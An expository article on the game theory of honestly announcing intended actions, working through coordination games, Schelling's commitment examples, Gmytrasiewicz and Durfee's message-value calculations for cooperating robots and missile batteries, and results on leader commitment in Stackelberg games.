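# Whether honestly announcing an intended action benefits the speaker and helps coordination

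## What counts as an honest announcement of an action?

In a standard example from game theory, two people want to spend an evening together but prefer different places. Each would rather go to the other's favourite place than spend the evening apart, and each has to set out without knowing where the other is heading. Economists call this game the Battle of the Sexes, after the version in Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book, in which the man prefers a prize fight and the woman the ballet. Guarnieri and Luzzati (2018), in *Some reflections on the “battle of the sexes”*, trace the game to that book and note that Luce and Raiffa already considered what happens if one of the pair first says where he or she will go. A partner who believes the statement does best to follow. But Luce and Raiffa also saw that an arrogant announcement may cause resentment and so change the partner's preferences.

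An honest announcement is a statement of the form "I will do X" from an agent that intends to do X and then does it. We call this agent the speaker, and the agent that hears the announcement and then chooses its own action the listener. To see what an announcement can change, we first need to know what the two agents would do without it.

### Reading a payoff table

A payoff is a number that stands for how much an agent values an outcome. Where chance enters, agents compare expected payoffs, that is, averages weighted by probability. With the numbers that Ellingsen and Östling use in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, the Battle of the Sexes looks like this:

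| | Listener goes to speaker's favourite | Listener goes to own favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker goes to own favourite** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Speaker goes to listener's favourite** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The speaker chooses a row and the listener a column, without seeing each other's choice. The first number in each cell is the speaker's payoff and the second is the listener's. Both get nothing whenever they go to different events. Guarnieri and Luzzati find these zeros odd, since someone who loves ballet presumably enjoys it a little even alone. Their objection has some merit, but the standard game is about people who value company more than their favourite event. In one of Guarnieri and Luzzati's variants, company is worth 3 and the favourite event 4, so each goes to their own favourite whatever the other does, and no announcement could bring them together.

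A best reply is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what it expects the other to do. If the speaker expects the listener to go to the fight, the speaker's best reply is to go there too. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither agent can do better by changing strategy alone. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, describes the players' beliefs in an equilibrium as self-confirming, because each expects what the other in fact does. The Battle of the Sexes has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes, one at each meeting place. The payoffs don't favour either equilibrium, so two sensible people can choose different places and fail to meet.

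### What happens if nobody speaks

In a third equilibrium, both players use mixed strategies, which means they choose among their actions at random with fixed probabilities. Let q be the probability that the listener goes to the speaker's favourite. The speaker gets 3q on average by going there and 1 − q by going to the listener's favourite. The speaker is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, and 3q = 1 − q gives q = 1/4. So the listener goes to its own favourite with probability 3/4 and, by symmetry, the speaker goes to its own favourite with the same probability.

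They then meet at the speaker's favourite with probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 and at the listener's with the same probability, so they meet with probability 3/8 in total. They miss each other with probability 5/8, either because both go to their own favourite (9/16) or because both go to the other's (1/16). Each has an expected payoff of 3 × 3/16 + 1 × 3/16 = 3/4.

Each player's expected payoff of 3/4 is poor, since even the player who gives way gets 1 if they meet. More generally, if meeting at one's own favourite is worth a and meeting at the other's is worth b, each player insists with probability a/(a + b) and expects ab/(a + b), which is always less than b. In Crawford's version, which uses payoffs of 2 and 1 instead of 3 and 1, each player expects 2/3.

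Any claim that an announcement helps compares it with a baseline, which is what the agents would get if nobody announced anything. Crawford argues that the baseline should be the random equilibrium, not one of the two successful meetings, because people with nothing to tell their roles apart have no way to settle on one favourite over the other. He reports that first-time players in experiments choose in proportions fairly close to the random equilibrium, though they do somewhat better on average than it implies.

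Players may do better still with a hint. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1960) asked people to name heads or tails without communicating. If both named heads, player A won 3 dollars and player B won 2; if both named tails, A won 2 and B won 3. Heads was chosen by 16 of 22 As and by 15 of 22 Bs, even though the Bs stood to win more from matching on tails. If Schelling had paired them at random, the As would have averaged about 1.66 dollars and the Bs about 1.25, compared with 1.20 each in the mixed equilibrium. The sample was informal, and the only clue was that people tend to say "heads" first.

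A gain measured from 3/4 therefore applies only to two agents with no custom or hint to guide them. When they have one, talk can add less, though it may still add a good deal. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a small town where the obvious meeting place is a bad diner at the railway station. Two friends who meet there because it is the obvious place get a payoff of 1 each. Either friend could raise both payoffs to 3 by naming one of the town's three better restaurants.

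### Three games for comparison

In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to meet but prefer different places. In the Stag Hunt, the players agree on the best outcome, but pursuing it is risky. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone.

| | Listener hunts stag | Listener hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
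| **Speaker hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Suppose a hunter thinks the other will go for the stag with probability p. Stag gives 9p and hare gives 8p + 7(1 − p), so stag is the better choice only if p exceeds 7/8. That is a lot of confidence to have in a stranger. Crawford reports that most people who meet a game of this kind for the first time play safe, which makes 7 a more realistic baseline than 9. (A mixed equilibrium exists here as well, at exactly 7/8, but Crawford sets it aside as irrelevant to behaviour.)

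The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from two suspects under separate questioning. Farrell and Rabin tell it as a joint enterprise in which each partner chooses how hard to work:

| | Listener: high effort | Listener: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Speaker: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Low effort is the best reply to high effort, because it gives 8 instead of 7, and also to low effort, because it gives 6 instead of 5. In the only equilibrium, both partners choose low effort and get 6, although both would prefer the 7 they would get if both chose high effort.

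Matching Pennies is a game of pure conflict. Each player shows one side of a coin. The speaker wins if the sides match, and the listener wins if they differ.

| | Listener shows heads | Listener shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Speaker shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the loser always wants to switch. A player loses if the other can foresee their next move. In the only equilibrium, both players show each side half the time and have an expected payoff of zero.

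### Announcements and similar statements

An announcement of intention concerns the speaker's own action and need not include anything else. In the experiments that Russell Cooper and colleagues describe in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989), a message only indicated which action the player planned to take.

A request differs from an announcement in that it concerns the listener's action. Ellingsen and Östling take this distinction from the game theorist Roger Myerson and analyze only statements about what the sender will do. Whether one says “I'm going to the fight” or “come to the fight” makes little difference in the Battle of the Sexes, but the same choice makes a large difference in the Stag Hunt. A hunter who catches hares gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if not. Even a hunter who plans to catch hares can therefore sincerely ask the other to hunt stag, but “I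 will hunt stag” is true only if the speaker is going to hunt stag.

A speaker can also predict their own conduct. Someone who says “I'll probably end up at the fight” is reporting a likelihood and may not have decided anything. Farrell and Rabin similarly distinguish talk about private facts from talk about plans. A job applicant doesn't change her ability by describing it, but a speaker who states a plan changes what the listener will do, and therefore what the speaker then wants to do. Someone who reports a completed action (“I'm already at the fight”) can lie about it but can no longer change it. Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, consider talk about both future intentions and past actions and find that the timing affects which messages a listener can believe.

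A promise gives the listener a claim on the speaker. Schelling suggests defining it as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release at will. People usually make promises in exchange for something. Someone who only announces a plan can change it without breaking an agreement. The field's vocabulary is not settled, though, and Myerson used "promise" for any message about the sender's own intended action.

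"I will do X" differs from a threat or a warning because the action does not depend on what the listener does. In Schelling's account, a person makes a threat when he says he will respond to another's misbehavior by doing something that he would, by then, rather not do. A householder who says he will shoot a trespasser is making a threat. If he says he will call the police, which he would want to do anyway, Schelling calls it a warning.

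The remaining case is a binding commitment, where the speaker can no longer change the announced action. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer who values a house at 20,000 dollars and would like to pay 16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows he would. He improves his position by making a higher price worse for himself, through an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. At a price of 17,000, he would now gain 3,000 on the house and lose 5,000 on the bet. The seller can see that he would be better off walking away, and must accept 16,000 or keep the house.

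Schelling's great contribution to the subject is the idea that limiting one's own choices can be a source of strength. He carried it into his 1960 book, where he argues that the power to commit oneself amounts to the power to move first. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding treatise on game theory, not the treatise itself. Myerson (2009) credits Schelling with great influence on the methods of game theory, though Schelling approached it more as an outsider or a critic.

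One of Schelling's cases is close to the border between talk and commitment. Two parachutists have landed apart and must find each other, and both dislike walking. One has a radio that can send but not receive. He states his position and says he will wait there. He could still leave, so in that sense he has only announced a plan. But his partner cannot reply with a counter-proposal, so she has to do all the walking.

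Without a commitment device such as the broken receiver or the bet, an announcement is cheap talk, meaning that it binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs, including the speaker's. It can still affect payoffs indirectly because listeners respond to it, though Farrell and Rabin complain that the name misleads some economists into thinking such talk cannot matter. In 1987, Joseph Farrell formally modelled non-binding announcements of intent using the Battle of the Sexes. As Ellingsen and Östling summarise it, he took the mixed equilibrium without communication as his baseline and assumed that both players act on their announcements when these are compatible. He showed that talk then raises both players' expected payoffs, though never to the level they would reach if they were certain to meet.

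### Sincerity and follow-through

An honest announcement requires the speaker to be sincere, which means intending the action when announcing it, and to follow through by later taking the action. Both are required because a speaker can do either without the other.

Suppose a partner in the joint enterprise says "I will put in high effort" and means it, but then realizes that low effort gives a higher payoff whatever the other partner does, and slacks. The first partner didn't lie, but the other's payoff depends on the work done, not on what the first partner intended. The damage is worse in the Stag Hunt, where a listener who hunts stag because of a sincere but later abandoned plan gets 0, when hunting hare would have given at least 7. If the plan fails by accident, for example because a train didn't run, the listener is just as badly off, even though the speaker is not to blame.

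An announcement can also come true without being honest. In the Battle of the Sexes, a speaker with no plan might say "I'm going to my place" to see what happens. The listener believes it and sets out for that place. Going there is now worth 3 to the speaker and going anywhere else is worth nothing, so the speaker goes. The announcement wasn't honest, because it reported a plan the speaker didn't have. It would be a mistake to trust the same speaker in the Stag Hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma just because this announcement came true.

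Intentions can be unclear even to the person who has them. Schelling asks whether a house buyer is bluffing when he says he is firmly resolved not to pay more than 16,000 dollars but has made no bet to bind himself to that limit. The buyer feels resolved because he is convinced that the seller will give in, and the seller does. He may not know what he would have done if the seller had held out. An observer can see whether the announced action took place, but usually has to guess what the speaker intended.

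## How does an announcement change the listener's prediction, and what is that worth to the speaker?

An honest announcement benefits the speaker only if the listener acts differently because of it. Each agent chooses by predicting what the other will do, which is hard when the other is making predictions too. The listener's choice depends on what it expects the speaker to do, which depends on what it thinks the speaker expects of the listener, and so on. An agent's model of another agent is nested if it includes the other agent's model of the first. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, cite research in which adults reasoned reliably about models nested up to four deep, with error rates of 5 to 15 percent.

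A listener that trusts the statement "I will do X" can skip most of this reasoning, because it already knows what the speaker will do. The computer scientists Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee turned this idea into a method for robots or programs to decide what to say. They treat speaking as an action like any other, which an agent should take only if it raises the agent's own expected payoff. Gmytrasiewicz, Durfee and Wehe presented an early version in *The Utility of Communication in Coordinating Intelligent Agents* (1991).

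### Where the nested model ends

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995), in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*, argue that a real agent has only a finite amount of information about others, so at some depth of "what I think you think" the speaker no longer knows anything about what the listener believes. Game theorists often let this chain go on forever and look for an equilibrium. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee instead stop at that depth and assume that all the actions in question are equally likely. They find the best reply to those probabilities, then the best reply to that reply, until they reach the speaker's own choice. If two actions are equally good for an agent, they treat both as equally likely. Economists' level-k model, in which each player replies to an opponent assumed to reason one step less, works in a similar way.

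The method always produces an answer, but the answer can depend on where the chain ends. In the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 3 and 1, a speaker who thinks the listener has no idea what the speaker will do expects the listener to choose the listener's favourite, since a half chance of 3 is better than a half chance of 1. The speaker therefore gives way and expects to get 1. If the listener reasons about the speaker in the same way, it gives way too, and they fail to coordinate. If the speaker adds one more layer, it expects the listener to give way and so chooses its own favourite.

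Once the listener believes "I'm going to my favourite", its best reply is to go there too, so the number of layers in the speaker's nested model no longer matters. The announced action, with probability 1, replaces the part of that model describing what the listener expects the speaker to do. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee call this truncating the model. The speaker still needs to know the listener's payoffs and what the listener knows about the world, since these determine the listener's reply.

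### The value of a message

Suppose that X is the speaker's best action if it says nothing, and Y is its best action after sending a message M. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee define the value of the message as

U(M) = (expected payoff of Y after M) − (expected payoff of X without M).

The speaker predicts what the listener will do with and without the message, and works out its own payoff in each case. Even if the speaker would take the same action either way, it can gain because the listener does something else. A message that doesn't affect anyone's decision has a value of zero. An example is a remark about the temperature at the centre of Alpha Centauri, made while two agents are assembling a bicycle.

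The speaker calculates U(M) before speaking, using its own beliefs, so U(M) is the gain it expects. The actual gain will differ if the speaker has misjudged the listener. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee count only immediate effects, so the formula leaves out any benefit from a reputation for keeping one's word.

### Two robots and two observation points

The main example in *The Utility of Embedded Communications* (Durfee, Gmytrasiewicz and Rosenschein, 1994) has two robots on a joint mission to gather information. Each robot can make one observation, and both benefit from all the information. An observation from point P1 is worth 2, and one from the higher point P2 is worth 4. A second observation from the same point adds nothing. Each trip lowers only the payoff of the robot that makes it. The speaker is closer to P1, so its payoff falls by 1 if it goes there and by 2 if it goes to P2. The listener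 is closer to P2, so its payoff falls by 1 if it goes there and by 2 if it goes to P1. In each cell of the table, the speaker's payoff comes first.

| | Listener observes from P1 | Listener observes from P2 | Listener stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speaker observes from P1** | 1, 0 | 5, 5 | 1, 2 |
| **Speaker observes from P2** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Speaker stays put** | 2, 0 | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |

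Both do best if each goes to the nearer point, which gives them 5 each. But trees stand between the listener and P2, and the speaker thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that the listener can see P2. The speaker also assumes the listener has no information about what the speaker will do.

If nobody speaks, a listener who can't see P2 has two options. Going to P1 gives it nothing, because the trip costs as much as the observation is worth. Staying put gives it 2 if the speaker happens to go to P1, so it stays put. A listener who can see P2 gives equal probability to each of the speaker's three actions. On average it would get 4/3 from P1, 11/3 from P2 and 2 from staying put, so it goes to P2. The speaker therefore expects the listener to go to P2 with probability 0.1 and to stay put with probability 0.9. The speaker's own options are then worth:

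- P1: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4
- P2: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2
- staying put: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4

The speaker goes to P2 and expects a payoff of 2, which is the baseline.

Suppose the speaker first says "I will observe from P2". A listener who can't see P2 learns only that the speaker won't be at P1. As far as it knows, going to P1 and staying put are now both worth 0. A listener who can see P2 would get 4 from going to P1, 4 from staying put and 3 from following the speaker to P2. In both cases the listener is indifferent between P1 and staying put, so the speaker assigns each a probability of one half. Going to P2 is now worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 to the speaker. The value of the announcement is 3 − 2 = 1.

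Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee note that a human listener would also infer from this sentence that P2 exists, which they leave out of the calculation. Including this inference wouldn't change the result, because a listener who knows about P2 is indifferent between the same two actions. How the listener chooses between them matters more. The announcement would be worth nothing if the listener always stayed put, and 2 if it always went to P1. The value of 1 is the average of these, because the calculation assumes that an indifferent agent is equally likely to do either.

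The listener's gain follows from the table, though the paper doesn't calculate it. When the speaker goes to P2 without saying so, a listener who can't see P2 stays put and gets 4. A listener who can see P2 goes there too and gets only 3, because the trip lowers its payoff without adding information. The average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9. After the announcement, the listener gets 4 whether it goes to P1 or stays put. It gains 0.1 on average, a tenth of what the speaker gains, and only because it avoids the wasted trip.

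Announcing P1 would be a mistake here, according to another calculation that is not in the paper. A listener who can't see P2 would stay put, and one who can would go to P2, just as they would have without the announcement. If the speaker keeps its word and goes to P1, it gets 1.4, which is 0.6 less than it would get by saying nothing and going to P2. The formula for U(M) would give this message a value of 0 because it uses the speaker's best action after the message, which is still to go to P2. That action would make the announcement false, so Y has to be the announced action when the formula is used to value an honest announcement.

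### Stating an intention or stating a fact

In this example, the speaker could instead tell the listener that there is an observation point, P2, behind the trees, twice as high as P1. The listener would then go to P2, and the speaker could go to P1 and get 5. This message is worth 3, compared with 1 for the statement of intention. The listener's main problem was not knowing about P2, and learning where the speaker is going doesn't solve that.

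Telling the listener about P2 works only if the listener has a reason to go there. Durfee and colleagues consider a variant in which observations from P2 are worth 4 to the speaker and nothing to the listener. A listener who knows about P2 would still stay put, hoping that the speaker will go to P1. They suggest that the speaker could pay the listener to go to P2, or threaten not to go to P1 otherwise. They don't evaluate the announcement "I will observe from P2" in this variant. By their method it would still be worth 1, because the listener would still be indifferent between going to P1 and staying put.

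In another example, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee reverse the ranking. The listener can now certainly see both points, so telling it about either is useless. The speaker doesn't know whether the listener has a solar panel, which would let it recharge at P1. The speaker is also camouflaged, so the listener may mistake it for a bush and expect it to stay where it is, or recognise it as a robot and expect it to head for P2.

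Without a message, the speaker can expect a payoff of 3. If it says "I am not a bush", the listener concludes that the speaker will go to P2 and avoids that location. The speaker goes to P2, and the listener goes to P1 or perhaps nowhere. The speaker then expects 3.5, so the message is worth 0.5. If the speaker instead says "I will observe from P1", the listener goes to P2 whether or not it has a solar panel. The speaker then gets 5, so the message is worth 2.

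The speaker can truthfully say that it is a robot or that it will take action P1, and either message improves the listener's prediction. But a listener who knows only that the speaker is a robot still has to work out what the robot will do, and the action it predicts doesn't lead to the best outcome. By announcing P1, the speaker can choose which action the listener responds to.

### When a true message does harm

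A true announcement can leave the speaker worse off than silence. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee return to the first two robots and replace the stand of trees with a single tree, so that the listener can see P2 with probability 0.99. The listener will then almost certainly go to P2, so the speaker does best to go to P1 without announcing anything, and expects 4.96. If it said "I will observe from P2", it would keep the listener away from P2 but would expect only 3. They don't calculate this loss of 1.96, but it follows from the same steps as before. In general, if the listener can see P2 with probability s, the speaker expects 1 + 4s from silently going to P1, so announcing P2 helps only if s is below one half.

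In decision theory, free information never has negative value to the person who receives it, because they can ignore it. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee point out that a message can have negative value to its sender, since the sender can't ignore the listener's reaction.

An unreliable channel can also make a message harmful. Let p be the probability that a message arrives and that the listener understands it. The announcement "I will observe from P2" is worth p in the original example. The speaker was going to P2 anyway, so it loses nothing if the message fails. Telling the listener about P2 is riskier, because the speaker gains only by going to P1, where it gets 1 if the listener doesn't move. This message is worth 3.6p − 0.6 if p is above 1/6. Below that, the speaker does better to go to P2 regardless, and the message is worth nothing. The statement of intention is therefore the better choice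 when p is below about 0.23, although on a perfect channel it is worth only a third as much as telling the listener about P2.

In both cases a doubtful message is at worst useless. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee use acknowledgements to show how one can do damage. Suppose the listener has sent a message saying that it can see P2, and the speaker has received it. The listener thinks the message probably got lost, so it expects the speaker to go to P2 and will itself go to P1 or stay put. The speaker can predict this, so it can go to P2 and expect 3.

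If the speaker sends an acknowledgement that is certain to arrive, the listener will go to P2, and the speaker can go to P1 for a payoff of 5. But if the acknowledgement arrives only with probability p, the speaker no longer knows which plan the listener is following, even though the robots are cooperating and the message is true. The speaker's expected payoff is then 1 + 4p for going to P1 and 3 − p for going to P2. When p is less than one half, both are less than the 3 the speaker could have had by sending nothing. The worst case is p = 0.4, where the speaker can expect only 2.6.

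### Do people choose the same messages?

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee compared their method with the choices of 32 graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering. The students read about two missile-defence batteries facing two incoming missiles, A and B. Only the first battery could communicate. It could send no message, announce that it would intercept A, announce that it would intercept B, report that it had both long-range and short-range interceptors, or report the position and warhead size of either missile. In four situations, the students picked the most appropriate of these six options and a second choice.

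In the first situation, A had the larger warhead. Without a message, the speaker expected the listener to fire at A with probability 0.78 and at B with probability only 0.15, so both batteries would probably fire at the same missile. Once the speaker had said "I'll intercept A", it expected the listener to fire at B with probability 0.92. Its expected payoff rose from 30.83 to 38.14, which makes the announcement worth 7.31. In three of the situations, the method found a message worth sending:

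| Situation | Best message by the formula | Value | Students who chose it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has the larger warhead | "I'll intercept A" | 7.31 | 24 of 32 |
| B has the larger warhead, but the listener probably can't see it | Position and size of B | 3.64 | 22 of 32 |
| The listener may have no short-range interceptors, which it needs to hit B | "I'll intercept B" | 2.63 | 27 of 32 |

The students disagreed with the formula most often in the second situation, where nine of them preferred to announce "I'll intercept B", a message the formula valued at only 0.09. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee suspect that these students didn't realise the listener could fire at a missile it couldn't see if it knew the missile's position.

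In the fourth situation, no message was worth sending. Most students seemed indifferent between sending a useless message and staying silent, with a slight preference for sending one. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee suggest that people may be used to talking just to stay in touch. This suggests a benefit that the formula leaves out, though students choosing from a list may also have thought they were supposed to pick a message.

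In the first situation, announcing the wrong missile, "I'll intercept B", had a value of −1.26 because it led the listener to fire at A, which gave up the better division of targets. Here, too, the formula doesn't require the speaker to keep its word. With the payoffs in the paper's diagram, a speaker who had announced B would do slightly better to fire at A, with an expected payoff of about 29.6 instead of 29.3. If it kept its word, its expected payoff would be about 1.5 lower than if it had announced nothing.

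The comparison shows that the method usually picks the message people consider sensible. It didn't test whether real listeners would respond as the method predicts, because the students only chose messages and nobody received them.

### A simulated missile defence

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee also ran a larger simulation in which the listener did respond. Noh and Gmytrasiewicz (1999), in *Demonstration of Rational Communicative Behavior in Coordinated Defense*, describe the same design. Seven missiles approach two batteries with three interceptors each, so at least one missile always gets through. The batteries fire in three rounds, and before each round one of them may send a message naming the missile it will intercept or describing its own equipment. An untargeted missile adds its full warhead size to the damage, while a targeted one adds its warhead size multiplied by the probability that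 the interceptor misses.

The programs using the method played 100 episodes and the human teams, drawn from 20 graduate students, played 20. These are the average damage figures, rounded to whole numbers:

| Team | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Both batteries fully equipped** | | |
| Two programs | 717 | 652 |
| Program and human | 797 | 718 |
| Two humans | 800 | 710 |
| **Second battery has only long-range interceptors** | | |
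| Two programs | 852 | 787 |
| Program, with a human at the second battery | 863 | 843 |
| Human, with a program at the second battery | 896 | 816 |
| Two humans | 997 | 908 |

Average damage fell in all seven comparisons, by between 2 and 11 percent. The programs did better than the human teams, but the humans gained more from being able to talk, perhaps because they coordinated less well in silence. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee found that the teams differed from each other by more than chance would explain, but they didn't report a test of the difference between silence and messages.

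The averages also don't separate announcements of intention from messages about equipment, but in one episode described in detail, all three messages were announcements. Most of the missiles were heading towards one battery, so both batteries were likely to rank the same missile as the greatest threat. Without messages, both programs fired their last interceptor at missile G, and the total damage was 1,020. With messages, they hit six different missiles, and the damage was 664. The programs had estimated that the three announcements would reduce the damage by about 247 in total, but it fell by 356. In another episode, where the missiles were more spread out, they estimated a reduction of about 92 from their messages, and the damage fell by 91.8.

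Both batteries had the goal of limiting the same damage, so neither could gain by misleading the other. The simulation is good evidence that announcements help partners avoid duplicating work, but it doesn't show how agents with conflicting aims would use them.

### If the listener can't take honesty for granted

The main assumption behind these calculations is that announcements are truthful and that the listener knows it. For cases that involve lying, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee refer readers to their 1993 paper, *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust among Communicating Autonomous Agents*. They allow a speaker to change its mind when it learns something new, and argue that the speaker would then benefit from announcing the new plan. That is reasonable for the robots, because once the listener has heard "I will observe from P2", the speaker gets 3 by going there and only 1 by doing anything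 else. It has no reason to break its word, and if its plans did change, it would want the listener to know. In other games, a speaker whose plan changes may prefer to leave the listener with the old prediction.

In *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020), the listener has no guarantee that a message is true. It treats the message as evidence and considers how likely the speaker would have been to send it under different circumstances. The listener's conclusion depends on its prior beliefs, how well informed the speaker is, and how sincere the speaker is likely to be. To judge sincerity, the listener assumes that the speaker says whatever serves the speaker's own interests. For example, if a friend says it is 45 degrees outside, the listener considers whether he has checked the weather and whether he enjoys pranks.

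To decide whether the speaker would lie, the listener has to consider what the speaker wants and how the speaker expects the listener to react, which brings back the nested model that a trusted announcement had made unnecessary. Gmytrasiewicz ends the chain at a lowest level where agents don't model anyone else and take messages literally. An agent that considers M possible models of the other at each of l levels has to solve M to the power l separate planning problems, so ten models and three levels give a thousand problems.

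An agent can also make itself easier to predict by simplifying its own reasoning. One proposal concerns agents that draw conclusions by formal proof. One agent may use a powerful system of axioms that another has no grounds to trust. But the second agent may be able to prove that some weaker system is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true. If the first agent uses only the weaker system for the conclusions it wants to share, the second can rely on them, provided it can tell that the first has restricted itself in this way. That is possible if the first agent decides to do so early, after so little computation that the second can simulate the decision.

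In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take a closed box alone or together with a second box that contains a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The proposal can be applied to a version in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and so may doubt that the predictor can foresee its choice. The predictor can address this doubt by first limiting itself to a weak system that the agent knows to be sound. The agent can simulate the predictor up to that point, conclude that the prediction will be correct, and take only the closed box.

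## How much do both sides gain when their preferences agree or conflict?

If the listener believes the announcement and the speaker always keeps its word, the payoff table and the baseline determine how much each side gains. Economists call such situations leadership games or Stackelberg games, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued that a firm with one competitor benefits from committing first to how much it will produce. They call the speaker the leader and the listener the follower.

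### Announcing a single action

The speaker can find its best announcement by going through its actions one at a time. For each action X, it works out the listener's best reply, r(X), and its own payoff from that pair of actions. If u(X, Y) is the speaker's payoff when it does X and the listener does Y, the best announcement gives it

V = the largest value of u(X, r(X)) over all actions X.

V is at least as high as the speaker's payoff in any equilibrium where neither agent randomizes. If the speaker does X* and the listener does Y* in such an equilibrium, then Y* is a best reply to X*, so the speaker can get u(X*, Y*) by announcing X*. It will announce something else only if that gives it more. In the Stag Hunt, the speaker gets 7 by announcing hare and 9 by announcing stag, so it announces stag, and each hunter gets 2 more than in the safe equilibrium.

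This argument needs an extra assumption if the listener has several best replies. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, give an example in which the listener gets 1 whatever happens. The speaker gets either 2 or −1 from its better action, depending on which of two replies the listener chooses. The speaker gets 2 in one equilibrium, but announcing the action doesn't guarantee that payoff. Game theorists usually assume that the listener breaks ties in the speaker's favour, in which case the speaker does get 2 by announcing.

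The guarantee doesn't extend to mixed equilibria. In Matching Pennies, each player can expect 0 if nobody speaks. If the speaker announces a single action, whether heads or tails, the listener shows the opposite side and the speaker loses 1. The announcement removes the listener's uncertainty, which the speaker was relying on. In the Battle of the Sexes, that uncertainty hurts both players, and removing it raises the speaker's payoff from 3/4 to 3.

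### Announcing probabilities

A speaker that would do worse by revealing its move can still say "I will toss a coin". The listener then knows the probabilities but not the result. In Matching Pennies, this announcement doesn't lower the speaker's expected payoff, because both replies do equally well against a fair coin.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, showed that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in simultaneous play. They compare sets of payoffs, because ties can allow more than one result. The leader's lowest payoff from commitment is at least its lowest Nash equilibrium payoff, and its highest is at least its highest. In games without ties of this kind, commitment gives the leader a single payoff, which is at least as good as its best Nash equilibrium. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which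 an outside signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player and both want to comply. With three or more players, most of the conclusions no longer hold.

Part of the reasoning is simple. The speaker can announce the mixed strategy it would have used in its favourite equilibrium, and the listener's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply. Often the speaker can do better than that. In the mixed equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes, it goes to its own favourite with probability 3/4, which leaves the listener indifferent between the two places. If the speaker announces this probability and the listener goes to the speaker's favourite, the speaker gets 3 × 3/4 = 9/4 instead of 3/4, and the listener still gets 3/4. To make sure of this reply, the speaker can raise the probability slightly, to 0.76. (Announcing the place outright is better still for both.)

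Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that, barring ties, this kind of improvement is possible whenever both players use all their actions in the mixed equilibrium and the speaker's equilibrium strategy doesn't already have the highest guaranteed payoff. In Matching Pennies, the speaker's equilibrium strategy of flipping a fair coin already does, so there is nothing to gain.

Another of their examples shows how announcing a single action and announcing probabilities can divide the gains differently. The labels are added here:

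| | Listener joins in | Listener stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker is careful** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Speaker is careless** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The speaker gets 1 more by being careless than by being careful, whatever the listener does. Without an announcement, the listener therefore expects carelessness and stays out, and both get 0. If the speaker announces that it will definitely be careful, the listener joins in and both get 2. If the speaker instead announces a one-half chance of being careful, the listener expects 0.5 whether it joins in or stays out. If it joins in, the speaker expects 2.5, which is 0.5 more than from announcing that it will definitely be careful, while the listener expects 1.5 less.

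Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, call these two benefits the value of pure commitment and the value of mixed commitment. Here they are 2 and 2.5, measured against the silent equilibrium. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that, without ties, a single action can be the best announcement only if it forms an equilibrium with the listener's reply. "I will be careful" does not meet this condition, because the speaker would rather be careless once the listener has joined in, and a randomized announcement gives the speaker more.

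The extra half unit is risky, however. If the speaker is careful with probability exactly one half, the listener gains nothing by joining in and may stay out, which would leave the speaker with −0.5. If the probability is 0.51, the listener does better by joining in, but only by 0.02. The speaker then expects 2.49, but gets 3 less if the listener mistakenly stays out. After the plain announcement "I will be careful", the listener would lose a full unit by staying out.

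Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show that this is the normal case. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a unique best commitment. It is either a single action to which the follower has only one best reply, or a mixed strategy to which the follower has another best reply, besides the one the leader wants, that is worse for the leader. This is because, as long as the follower's reply stays the same, the leader gains by shifting probability towards whichever action gives it a higher payoff, until it plays that action with certainty or the follower is about to switch. Von Stengel and Zamir's result still holds, since the leader can get as close as it likes to the best payoff with a slightly different mixture, but the closer it gets, the less the follower loses by choosing the wrong reply.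 In a game of pure conflict such as Matching Pennies, this danger doesn't arise, because replies that are equally good for the follower are also equally good for the leader.

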